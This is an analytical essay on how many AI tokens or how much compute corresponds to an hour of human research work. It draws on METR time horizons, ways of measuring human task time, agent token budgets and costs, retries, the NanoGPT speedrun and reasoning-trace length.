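caseymilkweed, in *Compute as People*, reached a figure for METR's tasks from prices instead of tokens. About $80 of model use did 13 hours of human work, or roughly $6 per hour, which would rent an H100 from Amazon for half an hour. At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, the same $6 would pay for three hours. The brain estimate comes to 6.7 H100-hours if the chip runs at 15% of its maximum speed, so by this method the gap is between 2-fold and 13-fold. API prices include the provider's profit, though, so the real computation is probably smaller and the gap wider.

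Epoch AI overstates the gap between the two estimates. It says the brain method's estimate of 100,000 workers is around 500 times lower than its own estimate of 7 million, but the ratio is only 70. The 500 may be left over from an earlier draft with a median near 50 million, since the subtitle of Denain and colleagues' article still refers to "tens of millions" of workers.

Part of the remaining 70-fold gap arises because the two methods assume different day lengths. If both use eight-hour days, the brain method's estimate rises from 100,000 workers to 350,000, and the gap shrinks to 20-fold. The new estimate is just below 400,000, the bottom of Epoch AI's 90% interval. The table compares the methods hour for hour, so day length explains none of the gaps there.

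Chip utilisation, the share of a chip's maximum speed that it achieves in practice, doesn't explain any of them either. Epoch AI's total of 10^25 FLOP per day already accounts for utilisation, and Epoch AI used the same total for the brain comparison. The relation between chips and tokens does change quickly, though. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew only 2.6-fold. AI companies could settle the question of utilisation from their own records.

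### Is the brain estimate too high?

Uncertainty about the brain's compute alone could account for most of the gap. METR's tasks correspond to a brain that does between 3 × 10^12 and 1.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and much of that lies within Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 for modelling the brain's mechanisms. Thinking speed corresponds to at most 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is below Carlsmith's range even if GPT-5 is as large as Epoch AI thinks possible. If the brain needs 10^17 FLOP/s, every gap in the table becomes a hundred times wider. No experiment now available would settle how much compute the brain needs, because the answer depends on the most efficient software that could do what a brain does, and nobody has that software.

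Brain activity unrelated to the task seems too small to explain the gap on its own, though it is a popular explanation. About half of the human cortex serves the senses and movement, according to Xie and Alanwar, so leaving that half out would only halve the estimate. Lowering the brain estimate to Epoch AI's median would require leaving out at least 94% of the brain's computation. Zheng and Meister similarly distinguish an "outer" brain that handles the senses and muscles from an "inner" brain that makes decisions, and they admit they can't explain why the inner brain needs so many neurons.

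Three men with large injuries to the language areas of the brain could still calculate, so those areas are not necessary for arithmetic. Similar studies could show which other regions an analyst can do without, but they would be less useful for measuring how much computation the necessary regions do.

### Are today's models too small, or their tasks too easy?

The gap between the first and last rows of the table also reflects the difference in size between the brain and language models. If the brain does 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour and thinks 30,000 tokens, each token takes 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP. A language model would need 60 trillion active parameters to use that much compute per token, at least 200 times as many as Epoch AI assumes for GPT-5. The brain has at least 100 trillion synapses. A model with one active parameter per synapse, generating 30,000 tokens an hour, would use about 6 × 10^18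 FLOP per hour, which is close to the brain estimate.

This agreement doesn't show that a researcher's work requires a model of that size. Developers often release the same model in several sizes, so one could test this by giving all of them the same research tasks and comparing the FLOP each uses per correct result. If size matters in the way the brain estimate implies, the larger models should need far fewer tokens, or solve tasks that the smaller ones fail however many tokens they use. If a small model matches a large one by writing more, we can learn little from the number of synapses about how much inference an hour of research needs. Outsiders could run this test on open models but not on GPT-5, because OpenAI hasn't published its size. The table's figures for GPT-5 therefore have the same six-fold range as Epoch AI's estimate.

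Epoch AI's token figures may also omit some of the work, because Epoch AI prices the 100,000 to a million tokens on METR's tasks as if they were all output, but agents read far more than they write. caseymilkweed quotes an earlier study in which agents worked on AI research problems for eight hours and used about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens per run, without proper caching. On a model of the size assumed for GPT-5, processing these tokens would take 4 × 10^17 to 2 × 10^18 FLOP per hour of running time, which is within a factor of ten of the brain estimate. An hour of running time is not equivalent to an hour of human work, and caching would avoid much of this computation. Still, counting the tokens that the hardware actually processes, which anyone with the run logs could do, could change the measured row of the table more than any correction to the speed of thought.

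The explanation most relevant to forecasts is the choice of tasks. Epoch AI's count covers only work that GPT-5 could already do, and METR's figure comes from software tasks, on which models are unusually good. The brain estimate covers every task that a person can do. A pocket calculator can do an hour's worth of a person's long division with almost no computation, but that doesn't show how much computation the rest of a mathematician's work would take. The figures for language models may likewise be low partly because they come from tasks that models already do well.

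To test this, researchers could keep a list of tasks that current models fail and how long each takes a person. When a model first solves one, they would record how much computation it used. If the tasks solved later take 10^17 or 10^18 FLOP per human hour when first solved, then the early figures were low because the early tasks were easy, and counts like the 7 million would be far too high for the rest of a researcher's job. If they still take around 10^16, the brain estimate is probably too high for this kind of work. A random sample of hours from researchers' working weeks would be better than any list, because no one would have chosen those hours for being easy to score.

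## How is the human time for a research task measured?

Every conversion factor based on real tasks has *H*, the hours a person needs for the task, as its denominator. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* defines an agent's hourly cost the same way. Logs record an agent's tokens, but *H* usually isn't recorded, so someone has to time people at the task, ask an expert or a model to estimate it, or ask users how long they would have taken without AI. If *H* is twice its true value, the calculated tokens and cost per human hour are half of theirs.

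### Timing people

The most reliable method is to have skilled people do the task and time them. METR bases its time horizons on such timings, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes in detail. The longer tasks come from two collections, HCAST and RE-Bench. HCAST contains software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take people from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as making a training script run faster. The whole suite, which also includes some very short tasks, has since grown to about 230 tasks (METR, 2026).

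METR hires contractors, whom it calls baseliners. Most went to one of the world's top 100 universities, and they average about five years of relevant experience. They work in the same computer environment as the AI agents, and METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earn bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other baseliners.

For HCAST, METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If two people finish a task in one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because it better predicts which tasks models can do. But an employer would pay for all five hours, or two and a half per completed task, so the geometric mean is slightly too low for a conversion factor.

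METR ignores failed attempts when it calculates times, and only 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. Kwa and colleagues explain that many baseliners failed for reasons that wouldn't apply to a model, such as lacking the expertise or giving up early because the payment scheme made it profitable to move on to another task. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* expresses some doubt about the times for similar reasons: baseliners could drop tasks on which they were stuck, and most had to stop after about eight hours. Kwa and colleagues agree that leaving out failures makes the times too short, especially on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeed.

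This also treats people and agents unequally. The formula *T* / (*p* × *H*) counts the agent's failed attempts, but *H* leaves out the people's. If half of those who try a four-hour task give up after four hours, each finished task takes eight hours of work, and using eight hours instead of four would halve the conversion factor. It is hard to say how many of the human failures in METR's data should count. Judged by the same method as the models, METR's baseliners had a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although METR was paying them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider the 1.5-hour figure artificially low. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that even these imperfect human success rates are a better standard for models than a fixed rate such as 50%.

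RE-Bench avoids the problem by giving its human baseliners a fixed eight hours to score as high as they can. An agent succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. The baseliners could use AI tools, so their scores may be higher than people would reach without them.

If nobody finishes an HCAST task, METR has no completion times to average and has to estimate how long the task takes. Very long tasks are also scarce, and METR warns that its time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. A research project that takes months is far beyond that limit.

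### Newcomers and insiders

A baseliner is new to the code. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with maintainers, the people who look after the code, on some real repair jobs from one of METR's own code repositories. A maintainer then scored each repair from 0 (wrong) to 1 (ready to use).

| Job | Maintainer | Newcomer | Newcomer's score | Extra minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
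| Fix a crash in a chart-drawing step | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 76 |
| Add weights to a resampling calculation | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 93 |
| Half of a two-part repair | 5 min | 69 min | 1 | 64 |
| Write comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 88 |

The newcomers took between 5 and 18 times as long, and two of their four repairs were worse. They often had to learn what a tool was before they could use it. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and expects someone familiar with the project to be faster.

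The last column suggests that the ratio depends on the length of the job. The newcomers needed between 64 and 93 extra minutes whether the maintainer took 5 minutes or 20, perhaps because getting to know the code took about as long for each job. If that extra time stayed at about 80 minutes, a newcomer would need only 17% longer than the maintainer on a job that takes the maintainer eight hours. Four small repairs can't establish this, though, and a newcomer to a research project that has run for years may have far more to learn.

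Models did about as well on these jobs as the newcomers' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. No model finished the comments job in about 30 attempts, though it takes a maintainer less than five minutes. Most scientists are insiders on their own projects, so an AI that takes over their short jobs replaces hours like the maintainers'. A conversion factor based on METR's baseliners is too low for those hours.

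### Expert estimates

Asking an expert how long a task would take is much cheaper than timing people. METR relied on estimates for 21 of its original tasks, based on informal test runs and the times of similar tasks.

Kwa and colleagues compared another set of time estimates with measured times. SWE-bench Verified contains real software problems that annotators sorted by how long they would take an engineer who had spent a few hours with the code. Four problems marked "less than 15 minutes" took METR's baseliners 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean of these times is 33 minutes, while METR had assigned 3.9 minutes to that category. Two problems marked "one to four hours" each took between two and three hours, within the estimated range. Part of the error on the short problems probably comes from the baseliners' unfamiliarity with the code rather than poor estimation.

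Insiders' estimates of how long their own work will take are also imperfect. Software teams often record an estimate before starting a task and then the time it actually took. In a sample of 1,000 such tasks in Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), the developers' estimates had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the actual times, where 1 would mean they ranked the tasks in exactly the right order and 0 would mean their ranking was no better than chance.

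### Estimates by a language model

A model can estimate times for far more tasks than an expert can. Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 conversations with users and estimate how long a professional would have needed for each task without AI. The average estimate was 1.4 hours.

Anthropic tested these estimates by rewording the question and by comparing the estimates with real times. Rewording changed them little, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between versions, but a model can be consistently wrong. On the 1,000 software tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the real times, close to the 0.50 for the developers' estimates, although the model saw only each task's title and description. The gap was wider for the correlation between the logarithms of the times, which was 0.46 for the model and 0.67 for the developers. Giving the model ten worked examples barely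 changed its results.

Claude also overestimated the human time for short tasks and underestimated it for long ones. These errors make the compute per human hour look too low for short tasks and too high for long ones. A study that relied on such estimates could find that AI needs more compute per human hour as tasks get longer, even if the true ratio were constant.

METR (2026) applied a similar method to 5,305 transcripts in which seven of its technical staff worked with the coding agent Claude Code. GPT-5 read a shortened version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful parts. METR compared 34 of these estimates with its staff's estimates. The model's were usually longer, and on average within a factor of two to three of the staff's. The correlation between the logarithms of the two sets was 0.83, which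 is higher than Anthropic's 0.46, but Anthropic compared its model's estimates with recorded times rather than with people's estimates.

A high correlation between estimated and actual times doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. If a model's estimates were all three times the actual times, the correlation would still be perfect, but every conversion factor would be a third of what it should be. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.65 between estimates from a model OpenAI uses and the times of the five fastest solvers on 1,000 programming-contest problems. The estimates were generally longer than the solvers' times, but contest winners are unusually fast, so the comparison can't show how much too long the estimates were.

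Even an accurate estimate of human time may include work that nobody would have done without AI. Epoch AI treats estimates made by models as an upper limit on the time AI saves, because engineers without AI would build less or build differently. In a small sample of projects, work that one METR employee would have skipped without AI made up nearly half of the time that all the work would have taken by hand.

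### Asking users

The easiest method is to ask people how much time AI saved them. If a scientist spends an hour on an analysis with AI and says it made her three times faster, *H* is three hours.

Such answers can be unreliable, as a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 shows. In the trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers did 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI allowed or forbidden at random for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

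For a task that took an hour with AI, the developers' belief implies 75 minutes without it (60 ÷ 0.8), while the measured effect implies 50 minutes (60 ÷ 1.19). The developers were wrong about whether AI helped, but relying on their belief would make *H* only 50% too long, a much smaller error than confusing newcomers with maintainers. The error could be larger where AI does most of the work, because users then have less experience of the task to remember.

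METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the first trial (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for new recruits (15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) considers these results unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants chose not to submit some tasks. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

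One developer finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI. Others found it hard to record their hours because they worked on something else while an agent was running. As AI tools improve, getting people to do research tasks without them becomes harder, so timed attempts without AI will be scarcest for the tasks where AI helps most.

Surveys avoid this problem but depend on respondents' memory. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times faster but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked the question, possibly because people use AI for extra, less important tasks, such as building an interactive display of their data. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could check public work by two of them and was confident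 that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

### One task, three conversion factors

Suppose an agent fixes the crash in METR's chart-drawing step using 270,000 tokens per successful repair, including tokens spent on failed attempts. Suppose also that a model estimates from the transcript that an engineer would need 30 minutes. The token count and the 30-minute estimate are invented, but the other two times are METR's measurements.

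| Source of the human time | Human time | Tokens per human hour |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer, timed | 81 minutes | 200,000 |
| Model's guess | 30 minutes | 540,000 |
| Maintainer, timed | 5 minutes | 3.2 million |

The agent did the same work in each row, but the conversion factor varies 16-fold. If all work were like this repair, the 19 trillion tokens a day in Epoch AI's count would equal the eight-hour days of 12 million newcomers or 730,000 maintainers. Both figures are correct, but a company that would otherwise hire a freelancer for the repair should use the first row, and one that would ask its own maintainer should use the last. The model's guess doesn't clearly match either case unless its instructions specify how well the imagined engineer knows the code.

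### Why a discovery has no definite human time

The tasks so far have a known goal, and people can repeat them. Suppose instead that an ecologist wants to know why a bird population is shrinking. She spends eleven months testing explanations that turn out to be wrong, then one month confirming the right one. Nine other ecologists each spend a year on the same question and find nothing. An AI system later solves a similar problem with a billion tokens. At 160 working hours per month, three values of *H* are defensible:

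| What counts as human time | Hours | Tokens per human hour |
|---|---|---|
| The successful month | 160 | 6.3 million |
| Her whole year | 1,920 | 520,000 |
| All ten ecologists' years | 19,200 | 52,000 |

The methods above tend towards the first two rows. METR told the model that read its transcripts to count failed and abandoned work as zero minutes, because an engineer wouldn't need to spend time on a feature the user no longer wanted. That rule makes sense for software, but the ecologist couldn't have skipped her eleven months, because she didn't yet know which explanation was right. Averaging only successful attempts would keep her year and drop the other nine. If the AI's billion tokens include its own dead ends, the fairest comparison is with the third row. But nobody keeps records of every scientist who tried and failed to answer a question, and some of those failures may have helped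 her by ruling things out.

Timing new people on a research task wouldn't settle how long it takes, because someone who already knows the answer only has to confirm it, and someone who doesn't may never find it. The timed tasks are also much tidier than research. Kwa and colleagues rated HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as unclear goals and changing circumstances. The tasks had 3.2 of these features on average and none had more than eight, but the team expects writing a good research paper to have between 9 and 15.

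A fixed time limit like RE-Bench's partly avoids the need to know how long a discovery takes. Researchers could give people and AI systems the same open question, allow the people a month, and measure how many tokens the AI needs to make equally good progress. They would need judges who can recognise progress before anyone knows the answer. If most people find nothing in a month, they would also need a great many participants to get a reliable average.

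## How many tokens do agents use on tasks with a known human time?

METR's software and machine-learning tasks give the most direct measurement of the conversion factor, because people have been timed on most of them and the agents' logs record their tokens. A 2026 reanalysis of this data on the forum LessWrong estimated the cost of each run. On tasks that take a person one to two hours, GPT-5's successful runs cost a median of $1.29. The reanalysis priced tokens at the average of a model's input and output prices, which for GPT-5 is more than $5 per million, so $1.29 corresponds to at most 260,000 tokens. That is at most 260,000 tokens per human hour for a one-hour task and 130,000 for a two-hour task, near the bottom of the 100,000-to-1-million range that Epoch AI used to count digital workers.

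Agents can use far more tokens than this. In AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, METR's David Rein put the limit at about 8 million tokens per attempt, about thirty times GPT-5's median. On the longer tasks, an agent takes 10 to 50 actions and reasons at length before each. It often drafts several possible actions, reviews them and picks one. Rein thought this was still at least ten times cheaper than paying a person, though he didn't have exact costs. METR raised the limit to 32 million tokens for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, partly because the model's interface made each action use more tokens. Tokens beyond the first 5 million helped only modestly.

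The agent could use up to 32 million tokens, but most runs need much less. Dividing that limit by the model's time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes would therefore overstate typical use, at 12 million tokens per human hour.

### How a token budget changes the time horizon

METR finds a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its results on all the tasks. The formula that Kwa and colleagues use is equivalent to

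> *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. Kwa and colleagues found that models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks four to six times shorter than *h*. A factor of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86. Every task affects the fit, so a success on an eight-hour task raises the horizon even if the horizon is only two hours.

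To see how the horizon depends on the budget, METR takes the finished runs, chooses a smaller budget, counts every run that needed more as a failure and fits the curve again. It repeats this for many budgets to get a budget curve. In the reanalysis, GPT-5's horizon grows from about 30 seconds at the smallest budgets to about 3.5 hours at the largest. The reanalysis uses later METR data, which give GPT-5 a longer horizon than the original 2 hours and 17 minutes. Some of METR's curves flatten and then jump at the end, because agents that are about to run out of tokens get a reminder to submit their answer.

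On other tasks, the curves don't flatten within the budgets evaluators usually allow. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets of 5 to 100 million tokens per attempt. Scores on three of the benchmarks kept rising well beyond the usual budgets. One of these was FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems with a usual budget of a million tokens. Newer models did better at large budgets mainly because they solved harder problems and solved them more reliably, rather than because they needed fewer tokens for the same problems. A model may therefore use many times more tokens on the hardest problems it solves than on the typical ones.

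### Ord's hourly costs

Ord wanted to know whether agents are getting more expensive per hour of human work. METR told him its total spending was a poor guide, because it deliberately keeps agents running after their results stop improving. He instead used the budget curves METR had published with its GPT-5 results, and looked for two points on each. The "sweet spot" is where the budget divided by the horizon is lowest. The "saturation point" is where the curve is so flat that spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

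| Model | Cost per human hour at a smaller budget | Cost per human hour near the model's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 (sweet spot) | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (two-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 (sweet spot) | $350 (90-minute tasks) |

A human software engineer cost $120 an hour on the same chart, so o3 at its limit cost almost three times as much as a person and still failed half the time. At both points, models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, models will first reach each new horizon at a price few companies would pay, and practical use will fall further behind METR's trend.

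Ord doubted some of the inputs. The chart covered few models, and METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's reasoning models from the price of o1, an older and particularly expensive one. He suspected the true costs were several times lower. A later METR chart, measured in tokens instead of dollars, supports this because it shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the others.

### Costs task by task

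According to the reanalysis, Ord's method would be wrong even with perfectly accurate prices. On a budget curve, the budget is the most an agent may spend on any one task. Ord divided it by the horizon, as if the agent spent the whole budget on a task of that length.

Suppose an agent always uses $1 of inference per human hour and has a two-hour horizon. Some of the successes that raise its horizon to two hours are on eight-hour tasks, which cost $8 each. If the budget per task is below $8, those runs count as failures and the horizon drops. The curve of horizon against budget therefore levels off only at $8. Dividing $8 by two hours gives $4 per human hour, four times the agent's actual rate.

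Similarly, GPT-5's median successful run on a one-to-two-hour task cost $1.29, but the model needed a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. Above $10, the horizon grew mostly because of successes on tasks that take people 4 to 16 hours. Across all the models in the reanalysis, Ord's kind of division gave $5 to $59 per hour, which was 9 to 64 times the median cost per hour of successful runs near the horizon.

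For recent models, those runs cost roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and the percentage did not trend upward as horizons grew. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains why the percentage matters more than the total bill. A larger task costs more in inference, but it also costs more to have a person do it, so AI becomes less competitive only if its cost rises relative to the human cost.

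The reanalysis also tested the trend directly by calculating the length of the longest tasks that a model has at least a 50% chance of completing for less than a set fraction of the human cost. This length doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether the cap was 1/4 of the human cost, 1/32 (about 3%), or there was no cap. If extravagant spending were driving the trend, the 1/32 cap should have slowed it sharply.

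The 3% may be too low. It leaves out failed runs, on the grounds that a company could set a low spending cap and still keep most of the successes. When the reanalysis included failures, the median rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs are expensive, and hardly changed for most other models. Successes may also come from the cheaper tasks of a given length. This bias matters less at the 80% horizon, where models complete most tasks, and costs there were still well below the human cost.

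METR's data give only the total tokens of each run, and the reanalysis priced half of them as input and half as output. Even if every token had been output, the true cost would be at most twice the estimate, because the average of the input and output prices is at least half the output price. If agents mostly reread cached text, the true cost is lower than the estimate.

The small number of tasks is a more serious limit. According to *How to game the METR plot*, METR's data for 2025 had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours. The reanalysis used tasks 0.79 to 1.29 times as long as the horizon, or 95 to 155 minutes for a two-hour horizon, so some of its medians must be based on only a few tasks. But wider and narrower ranges gave the same trend.

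The human cost is also based on METR's contractors, who were new to the code. Maintainers did a few of METR's own repair jobs 5 to 18 times faster. If that held for all these tasks, a cost equal to 3% of a newcomer's would be 15 to 54% of a maintainer's, at the same hourly wage.

The reanalysis is more convincing than Ord's essay on the cost of METR's tasks because it looks at the spending on each run. It also has better evidence on the trend, since it covers more models and newer ones. Ord commented on a draft but may not accept its conclusions. His curves still show that the last part of a model's horizon is expensive, because models complete the longest tasks only with large budgets. That expense matters to a company that wants the hardest work a model can do, but not to one that gives its agent only two-hour tasks.

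### What retries cost

If an agent can retry a failed task, the average cost per success is the cost of one attempt, including checking, divided by the chance of success. For example, a two-hour task costs $240 when a person does it at $120 an hour. If an agent succeeds half the time and each attempt costs 3% of that, or $7.20, it needs two attempts on average, for $14.40. Having a person spend 15 minutes checking each attempt adds $60, which brings the total to 31% of the human cost. With an automatic test that costs almost nothing, the total would be about 6%.

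This assumes that failures use as many tokens as successes, but a stuck agent may keep going until it hits its token limit. If GPT-5 used 260,000 tokens on a successful 90-minute task and the full 8 million on one failed attempt before it, the total would be 5.5 million tokens per human hour, 32 times the figure for the success alone. A lower limit would prevent most of that waste, but would also cut off the rare successful attempts that need many tokens.

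How fast the number of attempts grows with task length depends on why agents fail. In a 2025 analysis, Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human task time, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. An agent that completes half of all two-hour tasks then completes a quarter of four-hour tasks and a sixteenth of eight-hour tasks. In general,

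> *p* = 2^(−*t* / *h*)

so each success takes 2^(*t* / *h*) attempts on average. The table compares this with METR's fitted curve for an agent with a two-hour horizon, using a β of 0.86. It assumes that each attempt uses 200,000 tokens per human hour of task length, whether or not it succeeds, and it leaves out checking.

| Human time for the task | Attempts, constant failure rate | Tokens per human hour | Attempts, METR's curve | Tokens per human hour |
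|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1.2 | 240,000 | 1.3 | 260,000 |
| 2 hours | 2 | 400,000 | 2 | 400,000 |
| 4 hours | 4 | 800,000 | 2.8 | 560,000 |
| 8 hours | 16 | 3.2 million | 4.3 | 860,000 |
| 16 hours | 256 | 51 million | 7 | 1.4 million |
| 40 hours | 1 million | 210 billion | 14 | 2.8 million |

For a task that takes a 40-hour working week, the two models differ by a factor of about 75,000. If the failure rate is constant, cheaper tokens hardly help on long tasks. A hundredfold price cut would pay for fewer than seven doublings of the number of attempts, and each doubling adds only two hours to the length of task an agent can complete. A longer horizon helps much more. If *h* were 20 hours, the 40-hour task would take four attempts.

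METR's results don't fit a constant failure rate well. A constant rate would make the 80% horizon about 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found it was four to six times shorter. This is probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Some two-hour tasks are easy for a model and others are too hard for it, so its success rate falls more gradually with length than it would if tasks of the same length were equally hard.

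The fitted curve describes the average over many tasks, so the table columns based on it are right for a company that tries each task once and gives the failures to people. A company that keeps retrying the failures would spend more than the table shows, because after each round a larger share of the remaining tasks are ones the agent can't do. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and none of the table's numbers apply to those tasks.

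The failure rate also depends on whether an agent can recover from its mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read failed runs by two models and sorted them by cause. In 12 of 31 failed runs, the older model, a version of GPT-4, kept repeating an action that didn't work. The newer o1 did so in 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its runs, and some of those might have succeeded with a second attempt or a prompt to continue.

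Dividing the work can help even more. If a 16-hour task splits into eight two-hour pieces, and someone can check each piece before the next one starts, each piece takes two attempts on average. The task then uses 400,000 tokens per human hour instead of 51 million. However, METR chooses tasks that don't split easily. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

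All of this depends on recognising a success. METR's tasks are scored automatically, but most research has no such scoring. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers and told them either whether each one was right or only that it had been saved. Submitting repeatedly raised scores on every benchmark they tested this way, but feedback made a large difference on some, including a set of real software problems. METR (2026) cites a 2024 study by Brown and colleagues in which the share of problems solved by at least one attempt kept growing over thousands of attempts. Without an automatic check, though, common ways of picking the right answer stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

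### When another attempt finds nothing new

A research problem may have no defined endpoint. In July, METR (2026) published cost data for one such problem, the NanoGPT speedrun. In this public contest, people try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Contestants have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. Because the score is continuous, METR could compare how much improvement people and agents get for the same money.

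To estimate the human time, METR interviewed two leading contestants about six of their records. The contestants had spent about 140 hours on improvements that added up to 9.8%, or 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a model estimate the hours behind every record, and raised its estimates by 58% because they were too low for the six records. That gave about 16 hours per 1%. At a wage of $150 an hour, METR rounds the cost to $2,500 per 1%.

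METR then gave six models up to about $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the amount of spending at which it has achieved as much as a person would have for the same money. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero, because their apparent gains vanished when METR repeated the measurements. The highest were $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8. The larger amount would pay a person for 22 hours.

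At that point, a person and the agent each cost $150 per hour of human progress. The agent's cost is therefore 100% of the human cost, about 33 times the 3% on METR's software tasks. But experiments on the chips made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. If that was also true for Opus 4.8, inference alone cost $15 to $45 per researcher-hour.

The cost of matching an hour of a researcher's work varies widely within the same run. METR's results imply that Opus 4.8 gained its first 0.12% for about $120, or roughly $60 per researcher-hour, though a gain that small is hard to tell from noise. After $3,300 of spending, it had gained about 1.3%. The remaining $6,700 or so added only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, equivalent to two or three hours of human work at well over $2,000 per hour.

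According to METR, an agent that beats a person with its first $1,000 would not make the same gain again if restarted, because agents find only certain kinds of improvement and another run would look for the same ones. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, which were largely different combinations of the same few settings. The contest's maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Counting only the acceptable part would raise the cost of Opus 4.8's first 22 hours from $150 to about $250 per hour.

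The human figure is the weakest part of the comparison. METR left out the 500 hours that one contestant estimated he had also spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over his 18 records, those hours add 28 to each, more than the 24 hours per record that the two contestants reported on average. Including them would roughly double the human time and halve the agents' cost per researcher-hour. The expenditure horizon of Opus 4.8 also depends on the assumed human cost, rising to $14,400 if 1% of progress costs people $10,000 and falling to $120 if it costs $1,000.

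METR also thinks that its setup wasted money. Each agent had 32 chips throughout and ran many experiments, while human contestants mostly work on a single chip and told METR that they lacked ideas. A better setup would cost less, but METR doubts that it would help the agents find larger improvements. Cheaper tokens would save even less, since most of the runs would still have cost 70 to 90% as much even if inference had been free.

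## How much reasoning do models write to solve science and mathematics problems?

In METR's speedrun, most of the money went to running experiments on the chips. Mathematics problems and exam questions need no experiments, so nearly all the compute goes into reasoning, and the conversion factor depends on how much the model writes before it answers.

### One long trace or many

Reasoning models learn to write long traces through reinforcement learning. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains that developers reward a model for correct answers and penalise it for wrong ones, which makes it more likely to repeat the steps that led to correct answers. The simplest way to use more inference compute on a problem is to let one trace run longer. Each step can then build on earlier ones, but an early mistake can make everything after it wrong.

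The alternative is to run several traces in parallel from the same starting point. Ten traces of 50,000 tokens contain as many tokens as one of 500,000, but finish in about a tenth of the time. This requires a way to choose between their answers. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each trace is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote among five traces is right 68% of the time. If a checker can always recognise a correct answer, five traces produce one that it can select 99% of the time. With such a checker, the model can also run one trace at a time and stop at the first correct answer, after 1.7 traces on average.

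Voting works only if different traces can arrive at exactly the same answer, such as a number. Two correct proofs rarely match word for word, so proofs need a checker, which can be a program, another model or a person. In February 2026, OpenAI used ChatGPT to help verify another model's proofs for First Proof, a set of research-level problems, and for some problems people picked the best of a few attempts. The chosen proof then contains only a small part of the tokens used. Evolutionary search uses even more tokens, because it builds new candidates from the best earlier ones.

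### Do models write more where people take longer?

Reasoning models usually write more on problems that take people longer to solve. In 2025, Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same problems, drawn from seven types. These included arithmetic, syllogisms and ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the rule to a new grid. The team timed people to the millisecond but counted the models' tokens, because a model's running time depends largely on its hardware. Within each type, the models wrote more on the problems that took people longer. Across types, arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, while ARC took the most of both. A preprint of the study, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, reports the same pattern for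 four types of problem.

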